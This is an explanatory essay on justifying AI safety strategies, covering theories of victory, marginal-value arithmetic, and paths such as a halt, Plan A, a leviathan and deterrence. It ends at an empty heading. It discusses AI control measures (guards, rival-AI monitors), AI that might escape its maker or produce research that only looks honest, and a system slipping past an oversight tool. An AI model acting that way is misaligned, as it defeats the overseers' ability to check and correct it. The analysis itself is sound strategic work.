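# How AI safety strategies are justified: theories of victory, priorities and the timing of resources

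## What does it mean to justify a safety strategy?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The people working on it include researchers at companies and universities, civil servants, campaigners, and the philanthropists who fund many of the others. They have more possible projects than they can carry out, and they do not know how much time they have. A safety strategy is a choice of which projects to pursue, in what order, with how much money and labour, and by when. Justifying a strategy means giving reasons for it that would stand up to someone who preferred a different one.

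The question has become more pressing because AI is advancing quickly and large sums are being pledged to charity. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that AI models are "advancing at breakneck speed". The article appeared in November, just after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, about $112 billion at the listing price. A month earlier, Olson (2026) wrote in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the listings of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI will create the world's largest charitable organisations.

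Suppose a funder has $10 million to give in December 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds what in the field, has examples of four options. The funder could pay for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. One small fund in this area received more than 100 applications in its first round and paid out $132,000 to eight of them. The funder could also pay for a policy campaign, perhaps for liability laws or speed limits on AI development, both of which the donor Jaan Tallinn lists among his priorities. The other options are to pay for a training programme for people who want to enter the field, or to keep the money. Many Anthropic employees will have to keep theirs until spring because they cannot sell or give away most of their shares before then.

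An adviser who shows that the research would be useful has shown little more than that the money would not be wasted. The campaign and the training programme are useful too, and a dollar spent on one can't be spent on the others. Splitting the money does not avoid the problem, because a split is also a claim about where each further dollar does most good. Even the best of the three might be the wrong choice this month if the funder would know more or have better applicants by next year. Showing that the research should come first, and now, takes a different sort of argument, one that compares it with every other use of the same money, including later uses.

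### Theories of victory, endgames and existential security

In *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), Katzke and Bullock of Convergence Analysis propose that people who work on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that steer AI development, begin by saying what success would look like. A *theory of victory*, or path, describes a good end state and gives a plausible account of how to reach it. They call the end state the *endgame*, a term from chess.

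They set conditions on both the endgame and the account of how to reach it. The endgame must make the risk of catastrophe negligible and leave humanity free to decide later what it wants from AI. A perfectly safe worldwide tyranny would fail the second condition. The account must be plausible, which in their view rules out persuading every major AI company to voluntarily stop at once. It must also guide action, so hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier does not count. And it should hold up under different values of the *strategic parameters*, which Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes as the uncertain features of the world that bear on AI governance. Examples would be how hard alignment is and how soon very powerful systems arrive.

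The safety condition is called *existential security*, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is negligible, either permanently or for long enough to plan carefully. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a permanent dystopia. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* popularized the term "existential security". Ord, as quoted in *What is existential security*, calls it "a place where existential risk is low and stays low".

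Keeping the risk low is the harder part. A 1% risk each year compounds to about 63% over a century, as *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out. Ord finds that even with a risk of 1% per *century*, the world would last only 100 centuries on average. If instead the risk began at 1% and fell by a tenth every century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be better than 90%.

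Katzke and Bullock ask for less than Ord does: an expected time to failure of "several hundreds or thousands of years". At a constant rate, an expected thousand years means a risk of 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% a century, about ten times the level that Ord treats as only an excellent start. Their figure makes sense if security only has to last long enough for people to plan, and the planning then reduces the risk further. Two people who both aim at existential security can therefore have quite different outcomes in mind. Some familiar kinds of safety meet neither standard. Mutually assured destruction has so far coincided with an absence of nuclear war, but Katzke and Bullock do not count it as an endgame, because it works only while the nuclear powers behave roughly as rational agents.

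A theory of victory is easy to confuse with a threat model or a theory of change. A *threat model* is an account of how things go wrong, such as a developer losing control of a system or a terrorist using one to design a weapon. A *theory of change* is an account of how one project has its effect. For a training programme, it might be that forty engineers take the course, ten of them find jobs in safety research, and their results change how companies test their models. The funder could have a convincing threat model and a convincing theory of change for every grant and still lack a theory of victory, because they would not have described the world after the danger has passed or shown that better testing, added to everything else people are doing, would be enough to get there.

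Katzke and Bullock think that working towards one good outcome is generally easier than avoiding several bad ones, much as a chess beginner does better to learn one sound opening than to memorise every trap. They add that work against one threat can accidentally undermine work against another. The second argument seems stronger because it describes a specific way a field's efforts can conflict. The chess comparison is only an analogy, and some people doubt that a young field can work backwards from a desired outcome at all.

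The phrase itself comes from military strategy. Gray (1979), in *Nuclear Strategy*, argued that the United States lacked a theory of victory for nuclear war. Without any picture of how such a war should end, Gray asked, on what grounds could anyone choose a way of using the weapons? Roberts (2020), in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue*, took up the idea for present-day conflicts with Russia and China. In the war colleges' usual scheme a strategy lines up ends, ways and means. For Roberts the theory of victory is the causal reasoning that connects them, and if planners leave it unstated nobody can test it. A strategy that lacks one is "a loose collection of initiatives and misplaced hope". Heim, Burdette and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024), in *Denial Is the Worst Except for All the Others*, likewise separate the theory from the strategy that builds on it, whereas Katzke and Bullock put the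 strategy inside the theory. (The words have another military sense too: Bartholomees (2008), in *Theory of Victory*, means by them a theory of what victory *is*.)

Heim and his co-authors look for the conditions under which an enemy will stop fighting, so the enemy's decision marks the end of the war. Existential risk from AI has no such marker because there is no opponent to give up. This makes it especially important to define the endgame as a condition of the world and to have some way of telling whether the world has reached it.

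### Two ways to justify a priority

Once the funder has an endgame, they can reason backward from it to the present, working out what would have to be true at each earlier step. Suppose the endgame rests on an international agreement not to build certain systems. Governments will sign only if they can check on one another, and checking requires inspection tools that do not yet exist. A programme that trains engineers to build those tools therefore has a claim to priority, though on a different path it might matter much less. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues found this sort of dependence in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, where they judged policy objectives against nine high-level approaches. Better cybersecurity at AI developers looked desirable on almost all of them, while increasing America's lead over China looked less valuable on approaches that try to preserve an international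 balance of power.

The other way starts from the present and asks what one more dollar would do. This is *marginal value*: the difference made by one more unit of a resource, given what people have already committed. The usual tool for estimating it is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that advises people on careers, sets out a quantitative version under the names scale, solvability and neglectedness:

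good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first term, *importance*, is the good that would come from solving the problem, or a given share of it. 80,000 Hours estimates the second, *tractability*, by asking what fraction of the problem a doubling of effort would solve. The last, *neglectedness*, is large when few resources already go to the problem, because an extra dollar is then a bigger percentage increase. Multiplying the three terms cancels the intermediate units and gives good done per dollar.

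Some invented numbers illustrate the calculation. Suppose that solving alignment completely would be worth 1,000 units of good, that $200 million a year is spent on it, and that doubling this spending would solve 5% of the problem. Each 1% solved is then worth 10 units, each 1% increase in spending solves 0.05%, and an extra $1 million is a 0.5% increase. Multiplying these gives 0.25 units per extra $1 million. Now suppose that passing good AI laws would be worth only 400 units and that doubling the spending would again achieve 5% of the goal, but that current spending is just $20 million a year. The same calculation gives 4 × 0.05 × 5, or 1 unit per extra $1 million. An extra $1 million would therefore do four times as much good if spent on AI laws, even though solving alignment is the more important goal.

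The answer holds only for about the next million dollars. 80,000 Hours expects returns to diminish because people take the best opportunities first, and funding for AI safety is growing quickly. Manifund's figures for thirteen funders add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. If importance and tractability stayed the same, the next dollar after that growth would do less than a third as much good as before. The real fall is probably smaller. Many of the figures are best guesses, some money is counted twice, two funders have no figure for 2025, and the largest 2026 item, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, is for catastrophic risks generally.

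A worse problem is that the estimate treats the two options as independent. Suppose the laws would require companies to meet a safety standard, and nobody yet knows how to meet it. Until the research succeeds, the laws might be worth 40 units instead of 400. The campaign's score then drops to 0.1, and research scores higher. Someone reasoning backward would have noticed this dependence early, by asking what the laws need in order to work. But from backward reasoning alone, the funder would have learned only that the path needs both the campaign and the research, not which should get the next million.

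The marginal method also relies on an endgame more than it appears to. Estimating the "percentage of the problem solved" requires first defining what it would mean to solve the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more pressing by redefining it. A funder who scores "alignment research" against "AI policy" has already decided what each problem includes, and so has assumed at least a rough path to an endgame.

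### What there is to spend, and when

Dollars are a convenient unit for measuring resources, but a strategy also uses skilled labour, computing power, political influence and public attention, and some of these are harder to save for later than others.

Money is the easiest resource to save for later. A funder can invest it for years and then move it from research to campaigning with a single instruction. Turning it into work is harder. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". One reason is a shortage of people to choose the grants. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, but could find only three publicly named staff on the team responsible.

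A researcher's time cannot be saved for later. Skills last, and often grow with use, but people are slow to move between kinds of work. An experienced lobbyist, for example, cannot take over a machine-learning experiment next week. Unused computing time is also lost, and chips age, but the same machines can run a safety test in the morning and something unrelated in the afternoon.

Political influence depends on trust and particular relationships, so it can vanish when an official leaves office, and it rarely transfers fully from one cause to another. Money can even damage it. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, says it donates by default any equity from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its AI policy funding stays independent of any financial interest in the companies affected. Public attention is the hardest resource to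 store because it tends to follow events. The practical way to preserve it is to turn it quickly into something more durable, such as a law or a membership organisation.

These differences matter more if time is short, and it may be. The *critical moment* is the time by which safety work must be in place to affect the outcome, for example the date when a developer deploys a system that nobody can correct afterwards. Nobody knows when that moment will come.

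Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the funder's $10 million would buy one unit of useful research within a year, or three units if spent on training, but only after four years. Suppose also that the critical moment is at least a year away. Training is then the better choice if the chance that the moment is more than four years away is above one in three. A funder who puts that chance at 60% expects 1.8 units from training and should choose it, while one who puts it at 20% expects only 0.6 and should pay for the research. The two could agree on every fact about both programmes and still each be right, given their own estimates, to choose differently. The value of saving the money also depends on timing. At 5% a year, $10 million grows to about $12.2 million in four years, but it buys nothing for this purpose if the critical moment came in the second year.

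## Which paths to a good outcome have been proposed?

Most proposals concern *superintelligence*, AI that far outperforms humans at every kind of thinking, and fall into five broad paths. Governments could halt development at some limit. They could slow it down and use the extra time to have AI systems work out how to make their successors safe. A single authority armed with powerful AI could forbid everyone else from building it. Inventors could keep defensive technology ahead of offensive technology. Or states could threaten to sabotage any rival that races for dominance. Supporters of one path often borrow from another, but the most urgent work differs considerably between paths.

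### The nuclear precedent

Convergence Analysis finds that two of these ideas closely resemble proposals from the 1940s, when scientists and philosophers were asking how the world could live with nuclear weapons. For four years after 1945, only the United States could make them. The physicist Niels Bohr had already pressed for international coordination to prevent an arms race. President Roosevelt was interested but deferred to Winston Churchill, and Bohr's meeting with Churchill went badly. Albert Einstein and, for a time, Edward Teller, the "father of the hydrogen bomb", wanted a world government.

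The philosopher Bertrand Russell also wanted one international authority to have the sole power to make atomic bombs, but he proposed that America use its temporary superiority to insist that every country outside a close military alliance disarm. He thought that if this took a war or two, they would be brief. Einstein answered that a Soviet surrender would require a ground invasion, and that even the easiest victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and the Soviet Union would have to be policed for generations.

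Neither plan came about, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. That precedent is discouraging for AI, though the comparison is loose. Bombs have one purpose, whereas AI can also advance medicine and raise productivity, so giving it up would mean losing more. Thieves can also copy a trained model, which they can't do with a warhead. But AI, unlike a bomb, might pursue aims of its own, and that fear gives even a government that expects to win the race a reason not to enter it.

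### Halting development

A halt is meant to lead to a world that keeps using AI below some limit and builds nothing above it until people know how to do so safely. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a supporter whose case Convergence Analysis reproduces, argues that systems below the limit can supply nearly all the benefits people want from AI. If some benefits do require superintelligence, humanity can still build it later, but it probably can't reverse a decision to build it now.

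*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what a halt would involve. They presented it at IASEAI 2026, a conference on safe and ethical AI. They say many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and governments demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Licensing wouldn't solve the problem, because regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence any more than companies do.

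Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China limits the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training with more than 10^24 FLOP is illegal, training with between 10^22 and 10^24 needs approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The ceiling is about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 AI chips outside monitored facilities. If each H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two years to reach the ceiling.

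Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so as well as limiting computation, the draft bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would defeat the inspections. The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a new algorithm may need only a few clever people, whereas a large data centre draws a great deal of power and needs thousands of scarce chips.

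A halt must also cover every country that could continue developing advanced AI. Scher and his co-authors estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else reached the frontier. They concede that the political will does not exist today. They also list the agreement's drawbacks, which include forgoing useful AI, giving up America's technological lead and creating some new openings for authoritarian abuse. The urgent work on this path is to find the world's existing chips, design chips that reliably report how their owners use them, and persuade governments. Delay makes all of this harder, because cheaper hardware and better algorithms would let smaller, less visible projects become dangerous.

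*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares a halt to dangerous AI development with three alternatives: an American national project, light regulation, and mutual threats of sabotage. It finds the risk acceptable only if governments first build the means to stop such development and then use them.

### Buying time and using it

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, proposes a different use of the time. It recommends a strategy for governments, called Plan A, without claiming that they will follow it. Plan A also starts with a deal between America and China, but superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, and AI systems do much of the work of making it safe. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the change should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

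*AI 2040* also considers a full halt, called Plan S, but says that even a good version could collapse into another race within about a decade. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the test for choosing between Plan S and Plan A. A halt is better if the deal is stable and training stronger systems early on would add little to safety or create more danger than it helps prevent. Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and the stronger systems are both useful and safe to work with. The dispute with Scher and his co-authors is therefore largely about how long treaties last and whether nearly superhuman AI would be helpful or dangerous.

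*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes how the plan would work. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies keep training models there under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising it when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. Guards and low-bandwidth connections confine these AIs, AIs from rival companies monitor them, and humans investigate anything suspicious. The AIs then spend years on alignment research. Once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy.

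This path only works if there is a level of ability at which AI can do serious alignment research but can't yet escape. It also requires ways to tell honest research from research that merely looks good. Those problems are urgent, as is developing the inspection technology, which Alexander thinks is one to two years from ready. The authors worry most that a harmful design will get through all the safeguards. They also expect leading AI companies to oppose the deal, which the scenario gets around by assuming that America makes good decisions.

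The plan could leave the world worse off if the deal fails. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that the computing power built up during the slowdown could fuel a much faster burst of progress afterwards. This matters a great deal to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks a shortage of chips would have prevented the burst, but hardly at all to someone who thinks extinction is 99% likely anyway. To address the problem, the plan would place each country's data centres where its rival could seize them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada, so that each side would rather destroy its chips than lose them. Larsen accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if that threat is reliable, the inspections work, and secret projects are a serious enough concern to justify the speed.

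Plan A's moving ceiling also needs a way to measure capability. One candidate is *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, but it misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models grew more dangerous.

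The FLOP ceiling has a similar weakness, since better algorithms make models more capable without increasing the FLOP count. Any path that relies on a ceiling therefore needs a measure that still tracks danger once developers have a reason to get around the ceiling, and nobody has such a measure yet.

### Giving one authority the power to enforce safety

Convergence Analysis calls the AI version of Russell's idea the AI leviathan. One well-controlled AI, or an agency that uses one, would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system. The first developer to succeed might impose this arrangement, or several states might create it together. Its main attraction is that an agency with a decisive technological advantage, unlike a treaty, would not depend on every government's continuing goodwill for enforcement.

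The builder must be able to control the system from the start and stay ahead long enough to check that it is safe. Parikh, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, says one dominant power can succeed if it has a large lead or if AI is easy to control. A small lead might be enough if AI progress sped up so sharply that the leader pulled away, though the leader would then have little time to check for safety.

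Convergence Analysis says that the leviathan isn't worth it if the first system is more likely to have harmful goals than a halt is to succeed without it. It seems that the chance of harmful goals should instead be compared with the chance that the halt fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first system has a 40% chance of being harmful, that a halt has a 30% chance of holding, and that failure is fatal either way. Under Convergence Analysis's rule, a halt would be preferable, even though it offers a 30% chance of survival and the leviathan offers 60%.

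Even a leviathan that worked could lock in its designers' mistakes. The economist Samuel Hammond suggests a "bounded" version that humans can still overrule, but others could then capture whoever holds that power. The urgent work includes tight security against theft and control methods that hold up under time pressure. Someone would also have to decide whom the agency answers to, and Convergence Analysis admits the plan is badly underspecified on this point.

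In practice this path usually begins with a race. *Radical Optionality* describes a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the American government to bar private companies from the most powerful AI and run its own "AGI Manhattan Project". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at every kind of mental work.) Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe how supporters see such a race, using scores that only rank the outcomes. If both countries hold back, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. On this view the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither raced.

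Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, because a superintelligence powerful enough to be worth racing for is also powerful enough to escape its maker, provoke a war or undermine democracy in the country that wins. Suppose these dangers cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1 (these numbers are also invented). A country should still race if it expects its rival to, but it does better to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. Each government therefore most needs evidence that the other has stopped, and producing that evidence takes the same inspection technology that a halt requires.

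### Keeping defence ahead of offence

*Defensive acceleration* is a strategy in which inventors speed up technologies that protect people and delay those that mainly help attackers. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, introduced the term, building on an older idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The goal is for defence to stay ahead of offence indefinitely, without a worldwide ban or a single power policing the world. People can develop dangerous technologies once the defences are ready, so none is off-limits permanently.

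Companies will not do defensive research unprompted, because nobody pays them to protect people who aren't their customers. Governments would have to fund this research, reward firms that do it and ban some offensive technologies. The urgent projects include better cybersecurity, protection against engineered diseases, and tools for making AI safer.

The path fails if some attacks have no adequate defence. *AI 2040* itself treats biological weapons as giving the attacker a strong advantage, and favours stopping people from making them over relying on defences. It is also hard to tell in advance which side a technology will favour. For example, a program that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it first. And if governments must agree to hold back the offensive uses, they face the same bargaining problem as in a halt. Convergence Analysis concludes that defensive acceleration may work better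 as a supplement to another path. That seems right, because it would make a slowdown safer but would not by itself stop a company from building a system that no defence could contain.

### Deterring a race

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes that great powers will not trust one another. A voluntary halt would require all of them to stop together, and a single government-led project would be an attempt at a monopoly, which rivals would have good reason to resist. The paper proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that seeks dominance can expect others to sabotage its AI projects. It also proposes measures to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and encourages each country to build up its own industry to avoid depending on a rival.

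The strength of this idea is that it doesn't depend on generosity. States need only protect themselves, and they already spy on one another. However, they must be able to detect a dangerous project and reach it in time. Enormous data centres make that plausible, but the strategy would fail against a project that used hidden chips or went from ordinary to dominant in a few weeks. The urgent work is to gather intelligence on rivals' projects and give clear warnings about what would trigger an attack, so that nobody mistakes a routine expansion for a bid for world power.

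Deterrence looks weak as an endgame, though. Convergence Analysis objects that nuclear deterrence depends on rational leaders, and the same objection applies here. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states have a motive for preventive war if they believe AGI would let its owner dominate the world. Sabotage also doesn't help if a system escapes its developer's control before any rival notices. Deterrence might still allow time for something better. Plan A uses deterrence to hold an agreement together, through its data centres in Mongolia and Canada.

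### How the classifications differ

Convergence Analysis describes three theories of victory: the halt, the leviathan and defensive acceleration. Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describe nine "strategic visions". They arrange these visions by whether companies or governments are in control and by whether development is centralised or spread out, as BlueDot's *Visions of Victory* explains. For example, an American national project would be government-controlled and centralised, while most versions of defensive acceleration would be private and spread out.

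The IAPS paper then rates each vision red, yellow or green for the risk of AI takeover, the risk of war, the concentration of power, and feasibility, and describes these ratings as subjective. Four separate ratings are still more informative to a funder than one overall score, since a path can reduce one danger while increasing another. For example, a leviathan might end the risk of war between AI powers by concentrating all power in one place. People who disagree about a leviathan may agree on its effects but differ over which danger is worse.

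*Analysis of global AI governance strategies* favours cooperative development if alignment is fairly easy and there is plenty of time. It considers seeking a strategic advantage more viable if time is short or alignment is moderately hard, especially if cooperation looks unlikely, though this is inherently the riskiest of the three options. A global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, but it is the least achievable. This is a problem for a wait-and-see approach, because a moratorium takes the longest to negotiate and the world may need it more as time runs short.

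Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with the ways humanity might survive over the next few thousand years and find four. Scientific barriers might prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI, or humanity might ban it. If such AI does arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy people, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tried. The first of these would not count as a theory of victory for Convergence Analysis, since hoping for a technical barrier gives nobody anything to do. The others call for very different work:

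| How humanity survives | What to work on |
|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | Lesser harms, such as misinformation |
| A ban | Turning accidents into support for a ban |
| Alignment | Technical alignment, and treating AI systems well enough that they have less reason for conflict |
| Oversight | Tools to detect and disable dangerous systems |

The four stories act as layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. "Destroyed" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to run their own lives. One of the paper's examples is an "alignment fan", who gives scientific barriers a 10% chance of working. If they fail, a ban has a 20% chance, then alignment has 50%, and finally oversight has 40%. Multiplying the chances of failure gives:

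0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about a 22% chance of destruction.

The probabilities are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If each of the four layers has a 90% chance of working, the chance of destruction is one in ten thousand, and at 10% each it is about 66%. The method does show how much confidence an optimist needs, since even a 50% chance for each layer leaves a risk of just over 6%.

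The multiplication can also mislead a funder who assumes that work on one layer doesn't affect the others. Cappelen and his co-authors imagine a safety tool that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans more powerful systems, and ten years later one of them gets past the tool and destroys humanity. In the alignment fan's numbers, raising oversight's chance of success from 40% to 50% would cut the total risk from 21.6% to 18%. But if the same work lowered the chance of a ban from 20% to 4%, the risk would return to 21.6%. They don't claim that every accident is worth allowing, but they suggest that people who favour a ban prepare to use the accidents and near misses that happen anyway.

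### Is survival enough?

Most of these paths aim first at avoiding catastrophe. Convergence Analysis also wants to keep humanity's options open, but says that an endgame does not describe human flourishing. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026) questions whether avoiding catastrophe should be the only goal even for people who care above all about the long-term future. It challenges Bostrom's *Maxipok* rule, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

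The paper's main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would lower the chance of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would be permanently and somewhat authoritarian, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If survival without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without it and 1 × 95 = 95 with it. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government, because it lowers the chance of extinction.

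Forethought splits the effect of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (change in chance of survival × original value of surviving) + (new chance of survival × change in value of surviving)

For the world government, this is (0.01 × 100) + (1 × −5) = −4. With the other figures unchanged, the government would be worth having only if the risk of extinction without it were above 5%.

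Defenders of Maxipok can reply that the second part is usually negligible because the future will be either nearly worthless or about as good as it can be. Forethought calls this claim *Dichotomy*. It might be true if any decent civilisation eventually worked out what is good and pursued it, or if value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would come close to. Forethought doubts the first reason because people with lasting power might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. The second would not support Dichotomy if people divided the future's resources among groups with very different values. Another defence of Maxipok is that the effects of smaller improvements will fade over time. Forethought replies that this century could fix some institutions and values permanently, particularly if humans hand control to AI.

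The case against Dichotomy seems fairly strong. Its defenders have to show that almost no lasting future falls in the middle, but it is easy to imagine one that does, such as a permanent, moderately repressive government. Survival still matters a great deal. If the risk of extinction is 20%, removing it would raise the expected value of the future by a quarter, which few other achievements could match.

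If only survival matters, few paths look better than a leviathan that reliably prevents extinction, and the values of whoever controls it matter only if they threaten disaster. If the quality of the future matters too, spreading power becomes a goal in itself, and a slowdown has a second justification because it gives people more time to think before they make permanent decisions. Forethought would have major treaties expire unless governments renew them, and would temporarily ban space settlement. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* adds concerns about the welfare and character of AI systems, their power to persuade, and the concentration of power among people. A funder who cares only about survival might not fund any of this work.

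As a made-up example, suppose a surviving future is worth 100 and has an 80% chance of happening. A grant for alignment research raises that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, for a gain of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. A grant to spread power more evenly makes surviving futures 0.5% better, for a gain of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it looks four times as good. A believer in Dichotomy would answer that nobody can achieve that 0.5% improvement, because the futures in which humanity does well will end up about equally good whatever the funder does.

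## How can one check that priorities follow from a path?

Picking a path does not show that the work already under way leads along it. A funder who favours an international halt may find that most of their grants would matter only if the halt never happened. Anyone who has written down a path can check for this in six steps:

1. State the endgame precisely enough that people could tell whether the world had reached it.
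2. List the conditions that must all hold for the path to get there, roughly in order.
3. Estimate the chance of each condition, assuming that the earlier ones hold.
4. Write beside each condition the work that makes it more likely.
5. Look for conditions that nobody is working on, and for work that serves none of the conditions.
6. Repeat all this under other values of the strategic parameters, for example with much less time.

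The criteria that Convergence Analysis sets for a theory of victory are a good test of the first two steps, because a path that fails them isn't worth the arithmetic. For a proposed halt, they come down to these questions:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Security | Would the limit hold for centuries, or at least until people had planned what comes next? |
| Preserved options | Could humanity raise the limit later if it wanted to? |
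| Plausibility | Why would America and China sign? |
| Prescriptiveness | Who has to do what, starting now? |
| Robustness | Would the plan still work if powerful AI came in three years, or needed far fewer chips? |

A path can start with a temporary measure and become secure later. In its work on scenario planning, Convergence Analysis says it might be best to start with something achievable that gains time, then move to something that lasts. The list of conditions should then include that move, because a ten-year pause with nothing after it only postpones the danger.

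One can list the conditions mostly by asking how each part of the path would happen. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* does this for an American national project meant to give America a decisive advantage over its rivals. What would that advantage consist of? Would the ability to destroy other countries' nuclear weapons and AI systems be enough? How intelligent would the AI have to be, and could America use its advantage without violence? The answers affect what the project should build. If one specific capability is enough, aiming for that may be much safer than building a superintelligence and then deciding what to do with it.

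### A worked example

Take a path whose endgame is a worldwide limit on AI development that lasts until people know how to go further safely. Everything in the table is invented:

| Condition | Chance, given the earlier ones | People working on it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can find and monitor the world's AI chips | 0.6 | 60 |
| America and China sign an agreement | 0.5 | 25 |
| Every other country that could break the limit joins | 0.7 | 0 |
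| The agreement lasts until researchers solve alignment | 0.4 | 15 |

The chance that all four conditions hold is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.084, or 8.4%.

The words "given the earlier ones" mean that the 0.7 is the chance that other countries would join an agreement once inspections worked and the two strongest powers had signed and were pressing them to do the same. Someone who forgot this and estimated the chance that they would join if someone proposed the agreement today might put the figure at 0.2, and the total would fall to 2.4%.

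Suppose the funder can raise one of the chances by ten percentage points. Raising the last from 0.4 to 0.5 brings the total to 10.5%, while raising the third from 0.7 to 0.8 brings it to 9.6%. Ten points raise the total most when added to the lowest chance, because they increase that chance by the largest proportion. Here the last chance would rise by a quarter and the third by a seventh.

That doesn't settle where the money should go, because the points may have different prices. If ten points on the last condition cost $50 million and ten on the third cost $20 million, each $10 million adds 0.42 points to the total when spent on the last condition and 0.6 when spent on the third. The third is then the better use of money. In this example, the last condition is better only if its points cost less than 1.75 times as much as the third's. The common advice to work on a field's "weakest link"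 may therefore be wrong if that link is also the most expensive to strengthen.

Nobody in the table works on persuading other countries. This might be fine if they would follow America and China anyway, but nobody has checked the 0.7, and the first few people to work on the problem would probably find some easy ways to raise it. If the funder also paid 30 people to study bias in hiring software, their work would serve none of the four conditions. It might still help job seekers, but the funder couldn't justify it as part of this path.

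Planning for public support may have a gap of this kind. *Our current big stupid*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, describes a scenario in which job losses or something similar lead 40% of people to believe that AI could take over. The post complains that almost nobody on the forum writes about how governments could stop dangerous AI once they had that much support. A path that relies on public pressure also requires someone to work out what to ask for before the pressure arrives.

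### What a chain of conditions leaves out

The 8.4% is the chance that this path succeeds. The overall chance of a good outcome is higher, because if the agreement fails, alignment might still be easy or another path might work. If the chance of a good outcome after a failed agreement is 30%, the total is 0.084 + (0.916 × 0.3), or about 36%.

The other routes also reduce what the funder gains by improving this one. Raising the last condition to 0.5 adds 2.1 points to the path's chance of success but only about 1.5 points to the chance of a good outcome, because some of the worlds where the path now succeeds would have turned out well anyway. Raising the other routes' 30% to 32% would add about 1.8 points, but someone who looked only at the chain would not consider that option.

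Long chains are especially likely to mislead. Ten conditions with a probability of 80% each give a product of under 11%, and critics can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps. Multiplying is right only if every condition is necessary and each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. When one step fails, people often find a way around it. If China won't sign, for example, the countries that control the supply of chips might limit them without its agreement. In the survival stories of Cappelen and his co-authors, by contrast, any one layer is enough, so the chances of failure multiply instead. Most real plans combine both structures, so it helps to ask whether anything could replace each condition. A short chain can also mislead if it leaves out the hard part.

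### Repeating the check for other futures

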